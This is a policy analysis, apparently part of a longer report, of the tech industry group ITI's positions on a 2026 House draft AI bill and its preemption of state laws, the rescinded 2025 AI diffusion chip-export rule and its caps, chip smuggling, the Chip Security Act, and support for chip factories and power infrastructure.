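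ITI praised the draft. In a statement that Insurance Journal (2026) attributed to the group rather than to Oxman, ITI said that Congress "must set a national standard" covering AI development, deployment and adoption. This support for the bill's aim does not imply consent to outside audits, which ITI had not endorsed in its comments to NTIA. NetChoice, another industry group, also generally supported the effort but told Roll Call that it wanted changes to the "aggressive auditing regime".

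The draft would also have done little for most of the businesses Oxman had mentioned. He wanted relief for companies that "build and deploy" AI, but the draft let states keep regulating deployment. The ten-person seller of hiring software would have faced as many sets of state rules as before, and most of the relief would have gone to companies that develop models.

### The critics and ITI's answer

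Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the draft left oversight to a federal government that had "repeatedly failed" to pass meaningful protections. It also listed harms the draft did not address, including discrimination in housing and employment, consumer fraud and damage to young people's mental health. States could have kept regulating most of these as uses of AI, so the list is stronger evidence that the draft was incomplete than that its preemption was dangerous.

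Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected to the preemption itself. He told Roll Call that the draft turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling", leaving state legislators unable to respond to new harms as the technology changed quickly. The three-year limit reduces that danger, but AI can change a lot in three years. CAISI's authority would have expired at the same time, so Congress would have had to act again or leave the states to start over. The labour federation AFL-CIO also opposed preemption, telling MeriTalk that any attempt to "tie the hands of states" on workers' safety was unacceptable.

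Other opponents liked parts of the bill. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a group of organisations told congressional leaders that the transparency rules and workforce training were worth having, and that Congress could pass them "on their own merits". The legal scholar Charlie Bullock gave stronger praise. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written". His position is awkward for ITI because he wanted Congress to fix the bill and pass it, so ITI can't dismiss him as an opponent of federal legislation.

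ARI, Public Citizen and the other groups that wrote to the Senate in September also wanted federal law to set a minimum standard, so that states could pass stricter laws.

ITI's reason, given in Oxman's statement, is that if states can add to a federal law, a company may still have to deal with fifty state regimes as well as the federal one. This objection is fair if the federal law sets weak minimum standards, but it has less force if they are strong, because a state has less reason to write its own audit rule when the federal rule is already strict.

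One of ITI's own arguments also supports its critics. Flynn told senators that Congress should not set technical limits for export controls "in statute for years" when it cannot foresee how technology will develop. Carson's case against a ceiling rests on the same worry. If Congress is likely to misjudge the technology, it should hesitate before stopping the states from correcting its mistakes.

### From a ceiling to a floor

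The draft had trouble winning support from both parties. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy (2026), a Democratic panel, refused to support it the day it was released, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". The White House had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

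Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that the full text was not yet public.

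Political conditions have also become less favorable to a federal limit on state AI laws. Democrats will have a majority in the next House, and more than 250 state legislators have opposed federal attempts to override these laws. According to the August op-ed in Fortune, even industry lobbyists were coming to see preemption as a losing issue with voters.

On 7 December 2026, shortly before the start of the new Congress, ITI released a federal safety framework for frontier AI, which it presented as a "unified regulatory approach". Congress would have to limit stricter state laws to give Oxman what he asked for a year earlier, but Trahan's revision does the opposite.

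ITI's larger members could probably accept a federal floor if Congress set it high enough. If a federal law combined California's 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers, New York's 72-hour deadline for other incidents and Illinois's annual audits, most states would have little reason to add to it. Frontier developers would get much of the uniformity they want, but they would have to undergo mandatory outside audits.

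## Why did ITI oppose the 2025 limits on AI chip exports, and what does it want instead?

ITI's main objections to the AI diffusion rule were that the Biden administration was rushing out a complicated rule in its last days and that limiting sales by country would hand customers to foreign competitors. The complaint about haste was well founded, but the forecast about competitors looks weaker, at least for the three years the limits would have covered. ITI instead wants controls that allied governments share, more money for BIS, and federal help for companies that sell American AI abroad.

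### How the rule worked

The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement to the whole world, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's country:

- **Allies.** Buyers from 18 countries and territories, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions.
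- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau.** China, Russia, Iran and others stayed under the existing rules, and BIS would normally refuse a licence.
- **Everyone else.** BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached a cap for 2025 to 2027, and then refuse them. India, Israel, Singapore and most EU members were in this group.

BIS set the caps in "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The country cap was 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s, which is also the figure in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A country that bought newer, faster chips would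 have reached its cap with fewer of them.

The same calculation works for the rule's other limits:

| Limit | TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with a government agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Approved data-centre company, per country, by 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

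Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Purchases by approved data-centre companies, which had to meet security standards, did not count either. So a country could have imported far more than 50,000 chips if BIS approved the companies buying them. Approved companies based in the capped countries had their own allowance, which BIS set about a year behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

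The rule also required companies to get a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the main threshold in Biden's executive order. BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one, since a thief would have no reason to steal a weaker closed model. Foreign customers could still use even the most advanced American models over the internet.

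### The letters

ITI and four other associations wrote to the White House on 20 December 2024, before BIS had published the rule. Their joint letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), argued that caps would alienate partners in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East and drive them towards Chinese suppliers. The associations also doubted that anyone could enforce the caps. They thought that exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including their competitors', and that BIS lacked the staff to run a global licensing system.

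The published rule addressed part of this concern, but not the shortage of staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security would calculate each country's total itself from the purchase orders submitted with licence applications. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) included a dashboard for tracking the totals.

Oxman wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 7 January 2025. Freifeld reports in *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access* that Oxman criticised the administration's "insistence" on publishing the rule before Trump took office. "Rushing a consequential and complex rule to completion could have significant adverse consequences," he wrote. ITI asked the administration to issue a proposed rule instead, which would have let companies comment before it became binding.

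Oxman objected to the substance of the limits, saying that "arbitrary constraints" on selling "basic computing systems" would "cede the global market to U.S. competitors" (Fox News, *Biden looks to limit AI product exports*). He added that if the United States lost its advantage, it would be "difficult, if not impossible, to regain". An analyst at ITIF, a think tank on whose board Oxman sits, similarly predicted that many countries would choose China if Washington made them pick a side.

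BIS released the rule on 13 January. The same day, ITI and five other associations sent Biden a letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), asking him to stop issuing last-minute export rules. They objected mostly to the procedure, complaining that BIS had neither published a proposal nor consulted industry, and that the next administration would have to deal with any mistakes.

ITI had a good case. BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but it set the deadline for public comments on the same day, 15 May, so companies would have had to start complying before BIS could read all their comments. But a proposal published in January 2025 would have left the decision to Trump, so ITI's procedural request would probably have killed the rule or at least delayed it.

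### The case for a worldwide rule

A Chinese company could get around the earlier controls by buying chips in another country. BIS cited reports of Chinese companies using foreign subsidiaries to do this. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House China Select Committee (2025) made the same point to Raimondo on 2 January and added that Chinese users could rent restricted chips through cloud services abroad. They wanted "a global answer to the PRC's global circumvention efforts", though they accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" about the draft's complexity.

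A worldwide licence would have let BIS see where large orders were going, and the caps would have limited how many chips could be diverted through any one country. The rule also addressed part of the cloud problem by requiring buyers who used the exception for allies to promise not to rent companies from outside the allied group enough computing power to train a controlled model.

Later evidence suggests that chip smuggling was extensive. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The middle estimate was about 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power and thirteen times the rule's standard country cap. Feith also cited a March 2026 indictment that alleges a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips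 to China through Malaysia, which the rule would have capped.

It is less clear how much of this the rule would have stopped. A smuggler could have set up several shell companies and ordered up to 1,700 chips a year through each. BIS tried to limit this by excluding distributors from the small-order exemption and requiring sellers to report shipments of more than about 200 H100s, but it would have needed enough staff to follow up on the reports.

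### Would foreign rivals have taken the market?

Nobody can test Oxman's forecast directly, because the caps never took effect. The closest evidence comes from the controls on China. An article in Lawfare cites Federal Reserve researchers who found that chip controls reduced US companies' market value by more than $150 billion and that Chinese firms turned to other suppliers. This supports the mechanism Oxman described. But a fall in share prices doesn't measure lost sales, and a Chinese company that can't get a licence has more reason to switch than a company in Malaysia, which could still have bought American chips under the caps.

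Customers also can't switch unless another supplier has chips to sell. Feith cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2 per cent of the United States' 6.89 million. Chinese AI companies already complain of shortages at home, so Huawei would have had few chips to spare for India or Brazil.

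American chips have been scarce too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* argues that sales to China worsen "serious supply constraints" in the United States and allied countries. When demand exceeds supply, a company that can't sell to one country can often sell the same chip in another. The foundation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent and China's at 15. Feith and the foundation both favour strict controls, but their estimates would have to be far off for China to have replaced American suppliers by 2027.

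Oxman's warning is more plausible over a longer period. In written House testimony, Oxman (2026) cited a report that China was preparing up to $70 billion in incentives for its chip industry. If Huawei can eventually make enough good chips, it will be easier for it to sell them to governments that Washington has treated as second-class partners.

### The withdrawal and the gap it left

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to start, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The associations had used similar arguments,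 but BIS did not credit ITI. Others had pressed for the same result, including Oracle and a group of members of Congress in a letter of 30 April (Office of Rep. McCormick, 2025).

BIS promised a replacement but did not issue one at the time. Feith, who thought there were "some good reasons" to drop the rule, told senators that dropping it without a replacement had apparently created a loophole. The Biden administration had folded its older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into the diffusion rule. Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the president had said should not go to Chinese buyers. BIS issued guidance against this a year later, on 31 May 2026. Oxman had warned that haste would have bad consequences, and here BIS was hasty in scrapping the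 rule.

### What ITI asked for in June 2026

Flynn testified for ITI at the same Senate hearing as Feith. On export controls, he mainly asked the United States to reach agreement with its allies, especially on chipmaking machines. He said that companies in allied countries could legally sell China equipment that American companies could not, including deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. China was using these machines to make AI chips and to help develop more advanced machines of its own.

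Feith agreed about the problem and named Japan and the Netherlands as the main sources. They differed over how much pressure to apply. Feith supported the MATCH Act, which would push allies to align their controls and, if they refused, apply US controls to foreign products that rely on US technology. Flynn wanted the government to "work with partners and allies", but did not say what it should do if they refused. Companies in allied countries profit from the difference in rules, so their governments have a reason to prolong the negotiations.

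ITI also wants BIS to have more money. Flynn supported a $215 million increase for the 2027 fiscal year, about 90 per cent, which implies a current budget of around $240 million. He argued that slow licensing makes foreign customers doubt American suppliers. This is one of ITI's more persuasive requests, because BIS needs staff to catch smugglers as well as to approve sales. More funding would also address a complaint the associations made in 2024.

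Flynn asked Congress to leave technical limits to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The AI OVERWATCH Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, would write existing limits on the most advanced chips into law. Flynn's worry that a fixed limit would go out of date is reasonable. But he also said that companies need "clarity and certainty", and leaving the decision to the administration has not given them much of either. According to Feith, the government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them in July, and approved the more powerful H200 in December. A month later, BIS (2026) said it would judge licences for H200-class chips case by case. Congress could reduce both the uncertainty and the risk of outdated limits by setting a limit and requiring BIS to review it every year.

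### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require companies to track the AI chips they export. Flynn accepted that a company may have good commercial reasons to check where its chips are, but he objected to the government requiring it. He said a mandate would "create the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American AI, and pointed to European fears that Washington could use a "kill switch" to cut off cloud services. In an earlier statement, included in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI warned that a mandate would push potential customers "toward alternatives".

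Chipmakers had a more technical objection. In DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*, the association's chief executive, John Neuffer, opposed requiring "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. A location check usually needs a connection, and some secure data centres have no link to the internet.

Supporters reply that tracking would catch the usual method of smuggling. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* explains that smugglers declare a permitted destination, often in Southeast Asia, and then send the chips on to China. The exporter cannot check the declared destination against the real one. NBC News reported that in June 2026 six companies that track sensitive shipments told congressional leaders the bill would make American chip companies more competitive, because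 better security would reassure their customers. A tracking requirement might bring business to those six companies and to GeoComply, which sells location-checking technology.

Flynn's argument about trust is hard to weigh because he gave no example of a customer who had refused a chip over location checks. He also called allies' concerns about American technology "unfounded". If Congress accepted his argument, it would give up a way to detect smuggling to avoid encouraging fears that ITI itself thinks are mistaken. The technical objection is stronger, and Congress could test it with a trial on some exports before requiring tracking for all of them.

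### Support for exports, factories and power

ITI much prefers the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in 2025 to promote packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. The Commerce Department asked for comments in a Federal Register (2025) notice that October. In the Consumer Technology Association's *Request for Extension of Comment Deadline* (2025), ITI and 13 other groups praised the programme and asked for 15 more days to respond. Several federal bodies, including the Export-Import Bank, have since started AI programmes to help developing countries pay for such imports, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports Standards Financing to New Global Strategies*.

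Flynn asked Congress to make the exports programme permanent by passing the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act. So ITI wants export promotion written into law, but not technical export limits. This position has some logic, since a promotion programme does not depend on a chip's exact speed. But a later president would also find it harder to undo the help for exporters than the restrictions on them.

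At home, ITI wants public support for nearly everything its members need to build. Flynn praised the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. He asked Congress to extend the related tax credit, which covers only projects that start construction by the end of 2026, and to widen it to include chip research, design and materials. He argued for the extension on the grounds that a factory takes years and tens of billions of dollars to build, so companies need to know in advance what help they will get. This argument is stronger for new projects than for factories that companies would build anyway.

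To prevent the power delays he had warned about, Flynn also asked for faster permits and federal investment in power plants and transmission lines. He cited a forecast that the world would invest $7 trillion in data centres over four years, 40 per cent of it in the United States. He pointed out that a stronger grid would help other customers too. But he did not say how much of the cost the data-centre companies should pay, and households could end up paying for lines and power plants built mainly for ITI's members.
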